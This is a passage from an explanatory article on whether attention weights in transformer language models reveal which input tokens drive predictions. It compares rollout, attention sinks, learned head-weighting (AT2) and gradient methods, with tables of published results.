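|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention in the first layer agreed with the deletions about as well as rollout through all six layers. This fits the mixing explanation, because the vectors in the first layer still match the words. Rollout could also help explain a mistake. In one sentence that the network got wrong, rollout gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and making that noun singular flipped the prediction.

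The results on sentiment were much weaker. For a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. Some of the difference may arise because one noun usually determines a verb's form, while several words can determine a review's sentiment. But this test covered only 100 sentences, and Neely and colleagues found that attribution methods hardly agree with one another in DistilBERT. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared rollout only with raw attention, not with other methods for scoring words.

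According to Rola, rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, the normalization and the network that follows attention. Rola also notes that some models learn how strongly to weight the residual connection. The factor of 0.5 is therefore an assumption. In the example, ignoring the residual connection would raise the score of "dull" from 0.425 to 0.80.

Rollout has a further problem in language models that write text, where each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every later token puts half its attention on the first one, a quarter of the remaining share moves to the first token in each layer, after averaging with the residual connection. Over 28 layers, the share left for all the other tokens is $0.75^{28}$, or 0.03%. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised correcting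 for it before using rollout on such models.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six language models and found that the scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. Three of the six, including BERT, let every token attend to the whole text, so restricting attention to earlier tokens can't be the only cause.

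### Attention sinks

Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A sink gets a lot of weight although it carries little information about the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. The BERT separator mentioned earlier is also a sink.

Like the end marker in the translation models described earlier, a sink takes up weight that a head doesn't need for other tokens. A language model's first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reviews evidence that models learn to give early tokens high attention scores while those tokens' value vectors stay short. Sinks may be useful, because a head that puts its weight there mixes less information between the other positions.

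A token's position matters more than its meaning in determining whether it becomes an attention sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed token at a chosen position in every training text. At the second position, the fixed token drew attention away from the first token. When it was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token became the sink again.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy that Miller proposed in 2023, which adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax. With a constant of 1, the weights become

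$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

If a head gives three tokens a score of −5 each, ordinary softmax still assigns each a weight of 0.33. The altered version assigns each about 0.007, so the head's output can be close to zero without an attention sink.

People who draw heatmaps for ordinary models often drop the first token and rescale the rest. This is reasonable if that token, the attention sink, is inert, but that is uncertain. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis which argues that the sink holds structured information about the whole input. *Garbage Attention* reports that removing the start marker can badly degrade a model that learned to rely on it, even though many of the heads that attend to it seem redundant. A deletion test could therefore rank an empty marker among the most influential tokens. The test would then agree with the attention weights, but neither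 would show a developer which words of the review mattered.

### Learning how much each head should count

Averaging all the heads counts them equally, even when one attends mostly to a sink and another attends to the relevant word. In the football example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that one head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini put high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances mentioned in the answer. Two other heads they examined attended to seemingly unrelated words. *RCStat* (2025) shows a similar contrast within one layer. The best head attended precisely to the correct number, the average of the heads also highlighted several unrelated tokens, and the worst head highlighted mostly irrelevant ones.

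The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to weight the heads, mentioned earlier, is called AT2, for Attribution with Attention. It has a learned coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a whole sentence, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Here $a_{lh}(s)$ is the head's total weight on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. If all the coefficients are equal, the method reduces to plain averaging. Suppose one head gives sentences A and B weights of 0.30 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.60. The plain averages are 0.175 and 0.325, so B ranks higher. If the two heads have coefficients of 2 and 0.1, the scores become 0.605 and 0.16, and A ranks higher.

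Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from deletion experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, they randomly deleted about half the tokens, 32 separate times, and recorded the probability of the model's original response each time. They then chose the coefficients that maximized the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the logit of this probability. To delete a token, they blocked all attention to it in every layer, which also removes its influence on the other tokens' vectors. Training takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring a new response requires no deletions.

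They evaluated the method on three small language models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini summarized news articles and answered questions from supplied texts, and the scores traced their responses to those texts. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and here the scores also traced the answer to that reasoning. Each of the six datasets supplied 400 examples. There were two measures:

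- The top-5 drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response after deleting the five sources with the highest scores.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman correlation, over many random deletions, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the probability of the response.

AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as a method that uses many deletions to fit a new set of scores for each response. Averaged attention was especially poor for Phi-3.5-Mini, and in the football example it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. In their earlier work, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention was nearly as good as the deletion method for some models and very inaccurate for others.

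Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-Mini but spread over all the layers of the other two models, so a simple rule such as reading only the middle layers would not work for every model.

Once trained, AT2 was more than twice as fast as running Llama-3.1-8B once and eight times as fast as the backward pass that the gradient method requires. The deletion method needed at least 32 runs to perform similarly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2's scores to remove less important passages from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question depends on two passages among many distractors. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by 32 deletions per question.

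Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They scored regions of an image for their influence on each step of the written reasoning. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
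| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned coefficients for the heads | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because they are all positive, so the predicted probability rises with the number of regions that remain. Averaged attention does only a little better. Three other models gave similar results, with 0.40 to 0.41 for averaged attention and 0.29 to 0.31 for random scores.

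The coefficients are the same for every input, so differences between sources' scores come from the attention weights. This is strong evidence that the weights contain usable information about influence, and that a plain average doesn't extract it reliably. It doesn't show that any one head's heatmap is faithful, because the reader also needs the coefficients, which come from deletions.

Part of the advantage may come from the choice of measures, since training and evaluation both use random deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that the top-k drop and the LDS tend to favor methods that work by leaving sources out. With Llama 3 8B on one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, their earlier deletion method had an LDS of 0.83, while a method based on Shapley values had 0.16. Still, these measures are natural if influence means the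 effect of removing something.

### Comparisons with gradients in current classifiers

Basu and Chakraborty report the most favorable recent results for attention in classification. They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction was preserved. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the highest-scoring tokens did, so 50% is no better than chance. Each cell gives the win rate for attention, then for gradients.

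| Model | SST-2 (short reviews) | IMDB (long reviews) | e-SNLI (entailment) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61%, 56% | 44%, 43% | 64%, 30% | 71%, 49% |
| LFM2 | 45%, 42% | 50%, 54% | 67%, 45% | 57%, 50% |
| Llama 3.2 | 53%, 42% | 71%, 69% | 86%, 84% | 56%, 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53%, 46% | 53%, 47% | 85%, 97% | 48%, 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68%, 55% | 95%, 91% | 77%, 54% | 62%, 55% |
| Mistral | 58%, 47% | 84%, 78% | 71%, 51% | 52%, 61% |
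| DeepSeek | 62%, 41% | 85%, 70% | 64%, 55% | 49%, 39% |

Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons. In the cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined, gradients often picked function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", over words like "gorgeous". But many of the gradient scores were worse than chance, so doing better than them is weak evidence for attention. On short reviews, attention's scores ranged from slightly worse than chance to 68%.

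The test also measures only whether the highlighted words are sufficient. The same pattern appeared in 2019 in DeYoung and colleagues' classifiers, where attention usually beat gradients on sufficiency but lost to them on comprehensiveness. The newer results therefore don't show that attention finds all the evidence a language model used.

Some of the scores also depend on how the researchers removed the other words. A text with 80% of its tokens missing is unlike the training data, so Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with words from other texts and repeated the test. For Llama 3.2 on entailment, attention's win rate fell from 86% to 43%, while the rate for gradients stayed at about 83%. For Qwen 2.5, attention scored 77% with deletion and 78% with replacement, which is much better evidence that the highlighted words mattered. In 5 of the 28 cases, changing the method moved attention's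 win rate across the 55% threshold they required for positive evidence.

Huang and Chan note that such tests also depend on whether the researcher, after removing words, lets the model compute new attention weights or keeps the original ones. Keeping the original weights isolates what the words contributed through them. Jain and Wallace did something similar when they held attention fixed while calculating gradients. Huang and Chan also propose a score that combines attention with each position's value vector and the gradient of the label's logit. The score did well when they removed the important words from the inputs of Llama and Mistral models, but no method was clearly best when they kept only those words.

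Designers can avoid some of these problems by using a single attention layer. LinkedIn did this in a classifier that estimates how much each marketing channel contributes to a customer's decision. *LiDDA* (2025) reports that the aim was to limit the mixing of information between steps, and that the attention-based credit for each channel differed negligibly from an estimate of the channel's incremental effect. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't test whether attention explains individual predictions.

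Even when there are only a few sources to choose from, the one with the most weight may not be the most important. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a network in which each layer uses attention to decide how much to take from the outputs of earlier layers. In one part of the network, the source with the most weight had an average weight of 0.60, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. Removing the original word embeddings, which had less than half as much weight, lowered it by 6.38.
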